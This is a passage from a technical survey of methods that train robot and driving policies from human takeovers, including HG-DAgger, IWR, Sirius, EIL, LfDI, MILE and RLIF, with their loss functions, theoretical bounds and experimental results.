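| Learner's actions kept, no reweighting | 74.7% | not tested |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

HG-DAgger was no better than extra demonstrations on the threading task, so collecting recoveries isn't enough. A better policy runs into different problems, so IWR may have collected better data than HG-DAgger. To test whether this explained IWR's advantage, Mandlekar and colleagues applied IWR to HG-DAgger's data. Success rose from 75.3% to 87.3% on threading and from 69.6% to 85.6% on the coffee machine, so most of the gain came from how training used the data. The absolute figures slightly overstate every method's performance because they come from each training run's best checkpoint.

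### Dropping the mistakes before a takeover

IWR still copies the mistakes that made the supervisor step in, because $\mathcal{D}_R$ includes the pre-takeover segments. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, removed them in a system called Sirius. It sorts the data into four classes: demonstrations, recoveries, pre-takeover steps and the learner's other actions. A step in class $c$ gets the weight

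$$w(s,a,c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's real share of the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share the designer wants it to have. Liu and colleagues set $P^*$ to ½ for recoveries and 0 for pre-takeover steps. Demonstrations keep their real share, and the learner's other actions get the remainder. The pre-takeover segment is the last 15 steps, or about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time.

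To show the difference from IWR, we can add 29,800 steps of the learner's own actions to the earlier example and suppose that the 200 recovery steps came from ten takeovers. That makes 150 pre-takeover steps. If the average error is again the same everywhere, the shares of the loss are as follows.

| Class | Steps | Unweighted | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10,000 | 25.0% | 12.6% | 25.0% |
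| Recoveries | 200 | 0.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Pre-takeover steps | 150 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Learner's other actions | 29,650 | 74.1% | 37.2% | 25.0% |

IWR halves the influence of the demonstrations, while Sirius takes the recoveries' extra share entirely from the learner's actions. Sirius's approach works only if the learner has acted for long enough. With the original 10,200 steps, the demonstrations would keep a 98% share, leaving no room for the recoveries' 50%.

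Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with IWR, ordinary cloning and an offline reinforcement learning method on two simulated and two real assembly and packing tasks. They report success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware. Ordinary cloning did poorly on the data collected with Sirius, which again suggests that the weighting matters. On the simulated tasks, performance was best when recoveries had half the weight and fell when they had more or less. Removing the special treatment of any one class, including the pre-takeover steps, also lowered performance.

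Because the data keep growing, Liu and colleagues also tried deleting old runs. Deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers first worked best. On a nut-assembly task, training on the 500 runs kept this way worked at least as well as training on the full set of more than 3,000, and it converged twice as fast.

The evidence from real robots is thinner than that from simulation, with one training run per method and 32 trials of each policy. Only one operator supervised each task, so the 15-step window may not suit someone with slower reactions. A weight of zero removes a bad action from the data but doesn't teach the policy to avoid it.

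### Is the recovery worth copying?

HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius all assume that the recovery is worth copying. Reweighting makes this assumption more important, because a clumsy movement in one recovery counts 50 or 100 times as much as a movement in a demonstration. Teegavarapu and colleagues found in their pilot study that recoveries are often clumsy. Li and colleagues also warn that their own takeover data contain suboptimal recoveries and noise from panicking operators.

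Moving away from the goal can be useful, however. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instructs operators who take over to first move the robot back to a position well represented in the policy's training data, then complete the current subtask. The episode ends there, because later stages would otherwise start from situations the policy would not have reached alone. The idea is that backing off needs less precision than rescuing a half-failed insertion, so a policy can learn it from less data. The policy can then try again, and if each attempt succeeds half the time and failures are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time.

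Rewinding is rare in ordinary data. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found it in 3.68% of episodes. Operators who took over without special instructions also rewound little, taking between three and ten steps to complete the task for every step of rewinding. Operators who followed the rewind rule took between one and two.

On a two-armed robot that had to put a shirt on a hanger and hang it up, the policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. Hu and colleagues compare this with 75% for an earlier system trained on about 89 hours of demonstrations. The earlier system used a different robot and model, so the comparison with their own version of HG-DAgger, which RaC consistently beat, is more convincing. They also found that success rose with the number of rewinds per successful run. This is weaker evidence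 that rewinding causes success, because later policies had more training, which could have raised both numbers.

Policies can also copy recoveries into situations where nothing has gone wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) noticed policies backing away and regrasping unnecessarily. They attributed this to late takeovers, which fill the data with movements that only make sense after an error. They used a headset to show the operator where the gripper will go over the next 1.5 seconds, so the operator can take over before the mistake. Policies trained on these early takeovers made about a tenth as many needless recovery movements in successful runs.

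Fewer needless movements did not mean more successes, at least when the policy simply copied the operator. Averaged over four real tasks, HG-DAgger succeeded in 37% of trials with late takeovers and 40% with early ones, which is well within the noise for 100 trials each. A second change made more difference. While the operator has control, the software keeps asking the policy what it would have done, and training then favours the operator's movement $A^+$ over the policy's rejected plan $A^-$:

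$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(A^-)-\ell_\theta(A^+)]\bigr).$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the ordinary imitation error, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how sharply training separates the two. With early takeovers, the method raised average success to 54%. But it looks fragile, because with a mixture of two early and three late episodes its average dropped to 12%, while plain copying rose to 52%. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the drop.

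### Recoveries for pretrained robot policies

Many robot policies now begin as vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. These models are trained on images, language and the movements of many robots, and developers then adapt them to a task. Takeovers are attractive for this adaptation because the model can often do most of the task already.

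Jiang and colleagues' results with one such model, X-VLA, show that the benefit depends heavily on what the model still lacks. They adapted it with 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations and then added five episodes with takeovers, using HG-DAgger. When the task was to put a lemon in a drawer, success rose from 0–4% to 56–80%. The adapted model had already been completing 37–53% of the stages on average, so a few recoveries were apparently enough to get it past the stage where it got stuck. On towel folding, the same procedure added at most four percentage points.

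Weighting matters for these models too. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave recoveries half the weight when adapting a pretrained model to a robot arm with a many-jointed hand. It kept only the stretch from the last takeover to the end of each episode. After three rounds, the policy pulled a tissue from a packet in 19 of 20 trials and picked up a soft toy in 13 of 20. Without reweighting, it succeeded in 16 and 4 trials, and with the same number of ordinary demonstrations, in 15 and 7. Unweighted takeovers were slightly worse than demonstrations on the harder task, picking up the toy. Each recovery took about three seconds of human work, compared with ten for a demonstration.

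Half may be too much weight when the earlier data are plentiful. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fold a cardboard box after pretraining it on thousands of hours of demonstrations. Another ten hours of demonstrations raised its score to only 24%. The model seemed to have learned the overall task but couldn't make the small adjustments it required, so they collected takeovers in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours. Training then drew 80% of its data from earlier rounds, 10% from the new recoveries and 10% from the rest of the new episodes. Recoveries made up about 30% of the recordings in the first round and 15% in the second, so each recovery step counted roughly two times as much as one of the learner's own steps in the first round and six times as much in the second.

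Allshire and colleagues found this mixture better than training on whole episodes or on recoveries alone. One reason was that they happened to have recorded the demonstrations inside a cage and the takeovers outside it. A policy trained only on the new recoveries could use the background as a cue for how to behave, which made it worse. The same problem can arise whenever a small, heavily weighted set of recoveries differs from the older data in some irrelevant way.

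Large gains over the starting policy are common in this work. *Recova* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on human takeovers raised mean success on a set of manipulation tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%. But a comparison with the starting policy can't show how much of the gain came from the recoveries and how much came from more data and more training.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry to a simulated housework competition, collected recovery data by restoring failed attempts in the simulator and having people steer the robot out of them. Mean task scores were 0.367 with the recovery data and 0.267 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. As the main training run continued, the ordinary policy closed most of the gap without recovery data, and the paper concludes that the data had probably helped most while the model was undertrained.

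Li and colleagues controlled for extra training when they compared copilot corrections with full takeovers. They started from a pretrained model already adapted with 20 hours of demonstrations and trained every version for the same number of further steps. More training on the old data helped only marginally, as did adding an hour of new demonstrations. Both kinds of correction data did better, with an average advantage of 19% over demonstrations. Every version with new data weighted each new hour ten times as heavily as an old one, so the weighting can't explain the difference. With ten trials per policy, the size of the difference remains uncertain.

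## Using the timing of takeovers to label safe and unsafe states

Copying recoveries doesn't teach the policy which of its own actions to avoid. Spencer and colleagues designed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which uses the timing of takeovers to label those actions. EIL labels steps shortly before a takeover as bad and other steps that the supervisor allowed as good enough. The policy still learns to copy the supervisor's actions during the recovery.

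### Three constraints from one takeover

EIL learns a score $Q_\theta(s,a)$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that should be high for undesirable actions. In each state the policy picks the action with the lowest score:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\min_a Q_\theta(s,a).$$

This $Q$ is learned only from the labels. Although it is written like a critic, it doesn't estimate future reward or cost, and no equation relates its value at one step to its value at the next.

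After each episode, EIL sorts the steps into three sets. The last fraction $\alpha_L$ of the learner's trajectory goes into $\bar{\mathcal{G}}$, the bad set, and the earlier steps go into $\mathcal{G}$, the good-enough set. The supervisor's whole recovery goes into $\mathcal{I}$, the set of actions to copy. If the supervisor takes over after 60 steps and $\alpha_L$ is 0.25, the first 45 steps count as good enough and the last 15 as bad. The designer can also put the first fraction $\alpha_E$ of the recovery into the bad set, because the supervisor starts from a bad position.

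Each set imposes a constraint on the score, with $B$ as the threshold between good and bad:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_\theta(s,a)&\leq B &&\text{for } (s,a)\in\mathcal{G},\\
Q_\theta(s,a)&> B &&\text{for } (s,a)\in\bar{\mathcal{G}},\\
Q_\theta(s,a)&<Q_\theta(s,a') &&\text{for } (s,a)\in\mathcal{I} \text{ and every } a'\neq a.
\end{aligned}$$

A bad label marks an action as one to avoid but doesn't show which action would be better. A recovery label only ranks actions, so the same step can be both bad and worth copying. For example, when the car is almost at the wall, every steering angle may score above $B$, so all of them are bad, but the supervisor's is the least bad. The value of $B$ doesn't matter because it only shifts the scale, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0.

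Counting violated constraints would give a function that jumps and is hard to minimise. EIL uses hinge losses instead, which are zero when a constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_B&=\max(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-B) &&\text{on } \mathcal{G},\\
\ell_B&=\max(0,\,B-Q_\theta(s,a)) &&\text{on } \bar{\mathcal{G}},\\
\ell_C&=\textstyle\sum_{a'}\max(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a')) &&\text{on } \mathcal{I}.
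\end{aligned}$$

With $B=0$, a good-enough step that scores 0.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, and one that scores −0.2 adds nothing. The combined objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}[\ell_B]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^I_{\pi_\theta}}[\ell_C],$$

where $d_{\pi_\theta}$ describes the steps the learner takes under its current policy and $d^I_{\pi_\theta}$ the recovery steps that result. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between timing and copying, and was 1 in the car experiments.

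These three losses are all zero if the score equals $B$ everywhere, even though such a score can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Designers normally prevent this by adding a margin, which requires good steps to score at least a fixed amount below $B$ and bad steps at least the same amount above it. Without a margin, a low loss doesn't by itself mean few takeovers, and the result depends on where the optimiser stops.

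### What the guarantee covers

Like DAgger, EIL trains in rounds. The learner acts, the supervisor takes over if necessary, and the software adds the new steps to the three sets and refits the score to everything collected so far. Every change to the policy also changes the states it visits, which complicates the mathematics. Spencer and colleagues handle this as DAgger does, by treating training as a repeated game. In each round, the states the current policy visits determine a loss, and the learner incurs that loss before it can adjust.

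The learner's regret is its average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single setting of $\theta$, chosen in hindsight. Under suitable conditions, refitting to all the data drives the regret towards zero. At least one policy in the sequence has an expected loss, on the states it visits itself, no higher than the best loss in hindsight plus the regret. This is because the best policy in the sequence can't be worse than the average one, and the average loss is, by definition, the hindsight loss plus the regret.

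If no setting of $\theta$ fits the labels, the hindsight loss is large and the guarantee is weak. The guarantee also measures performance against the labels, so it can't correct wrong ones. It requires losses that are convex in $\theta$ (bowl-shaped, without separate local minima). That holds for the linear score that Spencer and colleagues used on their car, but generally not for a neural network.

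The same argument works for each part of the objective alone. If the learner trains only on the good and bad labels, the argument covers how well it satisfies those labels, so in principle an emergency stop is enough human input. The argument also covers how well a learner imitates recoveries when it trains only on the copying loss. Spencer and colleagues put HG-DAgger in this second case and point out that such a policy can be arbitrarily bad at avoiding takeovers.

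### Perfect recoveries, constant takeovers

Their counterexample has a learner that starts in state $s_0$ and can go left or right. Left leads to $s_1$, where the supervisor always takes over and demonstrates another left. Right avoids $s_1$ altogether. Each bad step and each wrongly copied action costs 1, which gives the four possible policies these losses:

| Action in $s_0$ | Action in $s_1$ | Timing loss | Copying loss |
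|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the top row copies the recovery perfectly but triggers a takeover on every run. Its copying loss is zero, the same as for the two policies that go right at the start, so a method that only copies recoveries does not favor going right. Adding the timing loss makes going right preferable. The policy in the bottom row has the wrong action in $s_1$ but zero total loss, because it never reaches that state.

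The counterexample applies to learning from recoveries alone, but HG-DAgger as Kelly and colleagues published it also trains on the initial demonstrations. If the supervisor has demonstrated the task from $s_0$ even once, going right, the data contain the choice missing from the recoveries, and a policy that fits the data will go right too.

A narrower version of the problem remains. Suppose the demonstrations keep a car within 20 centimetres of the middle of its lane and the supervisor takes over at 80 centimetres. The recoveries pass through the space in between, but only with the car already pointing inwards. The human data therefore has no example of what to do when the car is 50 centimetres out and still heading for the edge. A policy may generalise well enough to correct itself there, but the copying loss does not measure whether it does. EIL has data on these steps and can use it to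 address the problem, provided it labels them correctly.

### The small car

In the physical experiment, the score for each possible manoeuvre was a constant plus a weighted sum of four features: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how close it came to obstacles and how far it strayed from the intended path. The system learned to drive by finding the four weights and the constant. The supervisor, whom Spencer and colleagues had trained to be consistent, took over to prevent collisions and when the steering became jerky.

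The table shows how many steps each method needed before its policy consistently completed a right turn without a collision. The last two columns describe the policies after 24 rounds of 70 steps.

| Method | Steps under human control | All steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
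| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger was safer than EIL. It stopped colliding after half as much driving and ended up keeping about four centimetres further from obstacles. But its policy weaved and was about 60% jerkier than EIL's, which Spencer and colleagues attribute to a training set made up largely of abrupt recoveries. Cloning gave the smoothest steering but never learned to avoid collisions.

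HG-DAgger also had very little ordinary driving to learn from here. Every method received one example trajectory, when training runs were 50 to 70 steps long, whereas Kelly and colleagues began with 10,000 labelled steps. More demonstrations of smooth driving might have removed some of the weaving. The experiment therefore compares learning from timing labels with learning almost entirely from recoveries. It also gives only one set of figures per method, with no measure of how much they would vary across repeated training.

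In simulation, EIL clearly outperformed HG-DAgger, DAgger and cloning on both a corner and a straight hallway, whether counting human steps or all steps. But the simulated supervisor scored actions with the same features and linear formula as the learner. A real supervisor is unlikely to fit EIL's assumptions so exactly, and with a real one the methods' order by sample count reversed.

The 2021 journal article says that implicit feedback clearly improves performance. *Learning from Interventions*, the earlier conference version by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, concluded from the same car figures only that learning solely from recoveries can harm performance. This more modest conclusion fits the table better.

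### Where the bad segment begins

Everything EIL learns from timing depends on $\alpha_L$, which sets the length of the bad segment. If the segment is too short, the steps that caused the trouble are labeled good enough and the learner learns that drifting is acceptable, while a segment that is too long labels harmless steps as mistakes. Spencer and colleagues report that with poor choices of $\alpha_L$, performance declines smoothly until it resembles HG-DAgger's. Their 15-step segment worked well on the car, with a supervisor who reacted promptly.

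When takeovers are late, the decline can be much steeper. Zhu and colleagues tested EIL on three simulated driving tasks with human supervisors. It performed poorly when only a 5-step segment was treated as bad and everything else as good. It also performed poorly when all steps in a 30-step segment were treated as bad, which suggests that those 30 steps were a mixture of good and bad. As a compromise, they counted only steps outside the 30-step window as good.

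Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), avoids giving each step a label. It compares whole segments instead. The supervisor rates how late each takeover was on a scale from 1 (the car had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had crashed or could no longer be saved). A segment that ended in a takeover at level 3 must have built up more cost than a segment that passed without one when the supervisor's tolerance was 3 or lower. If $C(\sigma)$ is the sum of a learned cost $c(s,a)$ over segment $\sigma$, the model gives the probability that segment $i$ is the worse one as

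$$P(\sigma_i \text{ worse than } \sigma_j)=\frac{e^{C(\sigma_i)}}{e^{C(\sigma_i)}+e^{C(\sigma_j)}}.$$

Because only the summed costs are compared, training can assign high cost to steps that recur before takeovers and low cost to those that also occur in uneventful driving. The policy then minimises this cost on all states while copying the supervisor's actions where they exist.

In the following results, a failure means a collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side.

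| Task and measure | EIL | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, distance in simulator units | 130 | 510 | 928 |
| Highway, failures | 100% | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout, completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout, failures | 30% | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection, completed | 48% | 52% | 51% |
| Intersection, failures | 44% | 45% | 40% |

On the highway, EIL drove fastest and failed every time. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to EIL's optimism, because a late takeover leaves a long stretch of dangerous driving labeled as approved. On the roundabout, EIL failed somewhat less often than HG-DAgger, so late takeovers don't always make timing labels useless. On a simulated humanoid, with a program as the supervisor and 150 takeovers, EIL again did worst of the three methods, with a reward of 2,433 compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 3,863 for LfDI.

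Comparisons between segments carry useful information about late takeovers, but they don't determine the cost of individual actions by themselves. LfDI also depends heavily on other data and training terms. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisor's ratings with the tolerance level they had asked for in advance, highway failures rose from 34% to 58%. LfDI also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised, and without those the failure rate was 50%. Another training term assigns extra cost to small random changes in the supervisor's actions, and without it 99% of runs failed.

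The same trade-off appears when labels extend forwards in time. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, forecast where the learner would have gone if it had kept repeating its rejected action. Training then favours the supervisor's action over the learner's in the first $L$ forecast states. The supervisor never acted in those states, so the method assumes that the correction would still have been right there. However, a gentle turn that avoids an obstacle ten metres ahead won't avoid one two metres ahead. A small $L$ leaves risky states out of the data, while a large $L$ introduces wrong corrections. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between learner and supervisor that includes a term for each of these errors and one for imperfect optimisation.

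Another way to avoid choosing a cutoff between safe and unsafe states is to use only the order of the steps. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm during pick-and-place tasks. One version of the model learned a value that falls at every step until the takeover. Another let the value rise to a peak and then fall, with the time of the peak inferred from the data. The steadily falling value better predicted the time until a takeover, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the other version. Comparing neighbouring steps also worked better than comparing every pair of steps, which suggests that a takeover reveals more about recent changes than about how all the steps in a run rank.

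Training a value to fall until the takeover makes it much like a countdown, which gives it an advantage on a test of predicting how much time is left. Wang didn't use the learned values to control a robot, and we don't yet know whether a policy trained on them would need fewer takeovers.

### Learning from every step without a takeover

EIL divides the learner's steps into two kinds and treats all steps of one kind alike. MILE, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık, instead estimates how likely a takeover was at each step. It uses their model of the gate, in which a person takes over when their own action seems sufficiently better than the one they expect from the robot. MILE then adjusts the policy until the supervisor's actual decisions become likely.

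That model depends on the supervisor's $Q$, which nobody can observe, but it also allows differences in log-probability to replace differences in $Q$. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore let the policy they are training, $\pi_\theta$, stand in for the supervisor's policy $\pi_h$. A second network, $\hat\pi_\xi$, represents what the supervisor expects the robot to do. The predicted chance of a takeover becomes

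$$\hat p(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi_\xi}[\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)]-c\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $c$ is the effort of taking over and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability, as before.

Suppose $c$ is 3 and $\pi_\theta$ gives its preferred action a probability of 0.6. If it gives the action that the supervisor expects from the robot a probability of only 0.01, the log difference is about 4.1, and a supervisor who would choose the preferred action takes over with a probability of about 86%. If it gives the expected action 0.3, the takeover probability is about 1%. When the supervisor does nothing, training therefore moves the policy towards the behaviour that the supervisor let pass, but only far enough to explain the lack of a takeover. By contrast, IWR trains the policy to copy the learner's own actions, as does Sirius for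 most of its data.

For continuous actions, the training loss over $N$ recorded steps has two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
J_1&=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\bigl[\nu_i\ln\hat p(s_i)+(1-\nu_i)\ln(1-\hat p(s_i))\bigr],\\
J_2&=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,\nu_i=1}\ln\pi_\theta(a^h_i\mid s_i).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\nu_i$ is 1 if the supervisor was in control and 0 otherwise, and $a^h_i$ is the supervisor's action. $J_1$ measures how well takeovers are predicted and trains both networks. $J_2$ is an ordinary imitation term for the recovery and trains only the policy. The total weights the two equally, and the robot uses only $\pi_\theta$ after training. Because both networks can change, training can sometimes fit a takeover by altering the expectations attributed to the supervisor instead of improving the policy. Pretraining the second network on examples of the robot's behaviour reduces this risk but doesn't remove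 it.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a lunar-landing game and three simulated arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. With one batch of data (15 episodes on the arm tasks), MILE was best or tied for best on every task. It tied with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius on the landing game and with RLIF on the peg task. They also ran 20 rounds of one episode each on the drawer and peg tasks. Within ten rounds, MILE matched the success rate of the program that supplied the takeovers, and it later surpassed that rate. The program used MILE's own gate model to decide when to take over, which gave MILE an advantage it wouldn't have with real supervisors.

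On the real arm's block-fitting task, MILE succeeded in 80% of attempts after four rounds of three episodes, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius barely improved on the starting policy. That policy came from 120 human demonstrations, but none of the methods could use them in later training, although HG-DAgger normally would. The comparison on Spencer and colleagues' car has the same weakness. When Korkmaz and Bıyık gave the competing methods demonstrations on the simulated drawer task, the imitation-based ones became competitive with MILE, though they levelled off at about the supervisor's success rate. MILE's advantage is therefore best established for cases where the original demonstrations are unavailable.

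MILE doesn't mark off a bad segment before takeovers, so it has one fewer setting, but it can't allow for late ones. It counts every step up to the takeover as accepted. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in after progress has stalled, so some of those steps are part of a failure the supervisor was already watching. MILE's networks receive the current state and the previous three, but a stall can easily last longer than that.

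Wang's comparison tentatively supports the same conclusion. An adapted version of MILE was significantly worse at inferring a person's goal and at predicting the next takeover than a model that combined the order of steps before the takeover with the correction after it. The adapted MILE also inferred the goals of people whose data it hadn't trained on significantly less well than those of people it had trained on. But Wang had to replace MILE's policies with value functions and guess at alternative actions by sampling nearby states, so the adaptation may explain some of its poor performance.

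### A driving function that learns its driver's taste

Takeovers can also reveal preferences that have little to do with danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that controls a car's speed using map data about bends and speed limits. Drivers often override such a system because they want to brake later or take a certain curve faster. The production version does not retain these corrections, so drivers must repeat them on every trip.

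Their adaptive version borrows EIL's division of the trajectory, on the reasoning that the driver's dissatisfaction begins before the foot reaches the pedal. It doesn't learn a score or a general policy, because ordinary drivers are too inconsistent for that. It edits a stored speed profile for one particular road. If the driver used a pedal from distance $d_0$ to $d_n$, the software stretches that stretch of driving backwards:

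$$d_i'=d_i-\alpha(d_n-d_i),\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

A correction between 100 and 160 metres then covers the road from 70 to 160 metres. The software can move the start back by at most three seconds of driving, and by less near sharp bends. It removes the jump in speed at the new starting point, averages the result with the existing profile because drivers tend to overreact, and then smooths it. If the system would have driven at 80 km/h and the driver chose 90, the system drives at about 85 on the next trip. When a driver changes the set speed with the control lever, the software adopts the change without averaging.

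Schwager and colleagues tested this with 43 people in a moving simulator, on a three-and-a-half-minute drive (approximately) along a winding rural road. Everyone used the ordinary system and then the adaptive one. On a five-point scale, general satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27; 34 people preferred the adaptive system, six preferred the ordinary one and three rated them equally. Satisfaction with the speed profile rose more, from 3.06 to 4.14. The share of driving time with any correction fell from 55% to 23%. Counting only pedal corrections, it fell from 22% to 12%.

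All participants drove the systems in the same order, because the adaptive one needed corrections from the earlier drives, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They were also regular users of driver assistance whom the researchers had recruited internally. The study didn't test a version that replays the previous trip's corrections unchanged. Remembering a higher set speed is enough to save the driver from entering it again, and speed corrections fell most, from 40% to 12% of driving time. The results are good evidence that drivers like a system that remembers their corrections, but they can't show whether extending the corrections backwards helped.

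Several participants preferred the new speeds but rated the ordinary system higher overall, because the adaptive one drove above or below the displayed speed without explanation. It also learned from accidental corrections, which drivers found irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues suggest that a future version classify the reason for each takeover and change the profile only where a driver intervenes consistently.

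## Penalising the actions that lead to takeovers

With EIL, a designer has to choose where the bad stretch before a takeover begins, and a poor choice leads to mislabelled steps. Reinforcement learning makes that choice unnecessary because the software penalises a single action and the critic passes the penalty back to earlier ones. Luo and colleagues use this approach in RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback).

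### How one penalty reaches earlier steps

RLIF trains in rounds, as DAgger does. The learner acts, and the supervisor can take over several times in one episode, for a few steps each time. The software stores every transition, including those under the supervisor's control, with the reward

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the supervisor takes over at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

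An ordinary off-policy algorithm then trains the policy on the replay buffer. The policy gets no reward for the task itself and isn't trained to copy the supervisor. With these rewards, the critic's $Q(s,a)$ is minus the expected discounted number of future takeovers.

How much less depends on the discount factor, which was 0.99. Suppose a car drifts towards the edge of the track until the supervisor takes over, and that every action on the way makes this one takeover certain. The action $k$ steps before the penalised one then has the value

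$$Q(s_{t-k},a_{t-k})=-0.99^k,$$

which is −0.90 ten steps earlier and −0.61 fifty steps earlier. Twenty steps earlier, driving straight on is worth −0.82. If the buffer also contains an example of steering back from a similar position with no takeover afterwards, steering back is worth about 0, and the policy shifts towards it. The estimates for even earlier steps then rise towards 0 too, because the policy can now escape from the position they lead to. The penalty ends up on the actions that take the car past its last chance to recover. In this way the policy can learn to avoid the approach to danger.

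This works only if the critic estimates the value of the alternatives well from a mixture of old demonstrations, clumsy recoveries and the learner's own attempts. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, an existing algorithm built for such mixtures, and changed only the data and rewards they gave it. RLPD trains several critics and updates them many times for each new step of experience.

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) is a forerunner of this idea. It taught a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements using disengagements, the moments when a person switched off the robot's autonomy. A network takes a camera image and a planned series of turns and predicts the probability of a disengagement at each future step. The robot then chooses turns that keep this probability low. After training on 17.4 km of driving with 1,926 disengagements, it covered an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements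 on new pavements, compared with 13.4 metres for a cloned policy. Training on more data from one 1.3 km stretch raised the average there from 101 to 218 metres.

Kahn and colleagues also trained a version of the Twizy's algorithm on the same data, with a reward of −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, which is almost exactly RLIF's reward. The robot travelled only 2 metres. They couldn't reproduce the original algorithm perfectly, so this result isn't good evidence against the reward, but it does suggest that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal.

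They assumed that a robot that avoids disengagements will also do its job. This was reasonable for their robot because the policy chose only changes of heading, so it couldn't avoid disengagements by standing still.

### What the theoretical bound compares

Luo and colleagues argue that RLIF can produce a policy better than the supervisor's own, and they back this with a bound on how far the learner falls short of the best possible policy. Let $V^\pi$ be the true task reward, discounted, that a policy $\pi$ expects to collect from the start. As in RLIF's gate model, the supervisor acts according to $\pi_h$ and judges the learner with a separate critic, which here belongs to a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\tilde\pi$ maximises the takeover reward, then

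$$V^*-V^{\tilde\pi}\leq\min\{V^*-V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\;V^*-V^{\pi_h}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best policy, and $\delta$ is the supervisor's tolerance, as before. $\epsilon$ is the larger of two fractions: the fraction of states the learner visits where its action differs from the supervisor's, and the fraction where it differs from the reference policy's.

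Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, so that with $\gamma=0.99$ no policy can collect more than 100. Suppose also that the best policy collects 80, the reference policy 75 and the supervisor 40. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the last term of the bound is 5, and the learner falls short of the best policy by at most 10. In the matching bound for DAgger, the supervisor's shortfall of 40 replaces the minimum, so the learner can fall short by up to 45.

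Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger doesn't follow from their results, because both are upper bounds. A method whose error is at most 45 may have an error of 3, while one whose error is at most 10 has an error of 8. Their one-state example is meant to show that the bounds are tight, but it doesn't establish which method is better on other problems. The DAgger bound also describes a policy that maximises the takeover reward when the supervisor judges with the critic of their own policy, whereas DAgger itself trains by supervised learning on the supervisor's labels.

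The assumptions are demanding too. The learner has to find the best policy for the takeover reward. The supervisor has to follow RLIF's gate model in every state, where $\beta$ can be any value above one half, although Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people respond to stalled progress rather than to a single bad action. The supervisor's policy and the reference policy must each trigger as few takeovers as any policy can. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the supervisor becomes more tolerant. With $\delta=1$ and $\epsilon=1$, the last term is 100, which equals the maximum possible total reward.

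### Supervisors who judge better than they perform

Luo and colleagues first checked the method on a six-by-six grid, where exact calculation could replace neural networks. The values it learned differed from the true ones, but the policy followed the right route from start to goal.

Their main simulations had three tasks: turning a pen to a target position with a robot hand, moving a two-legged walker forward, and moving a one-legged hopper forward. Policies of different quality acted as the supervisor. In the table, the pen scores are success rates in per cent, and on the other tasks 100 is the score of a reference expert.

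| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
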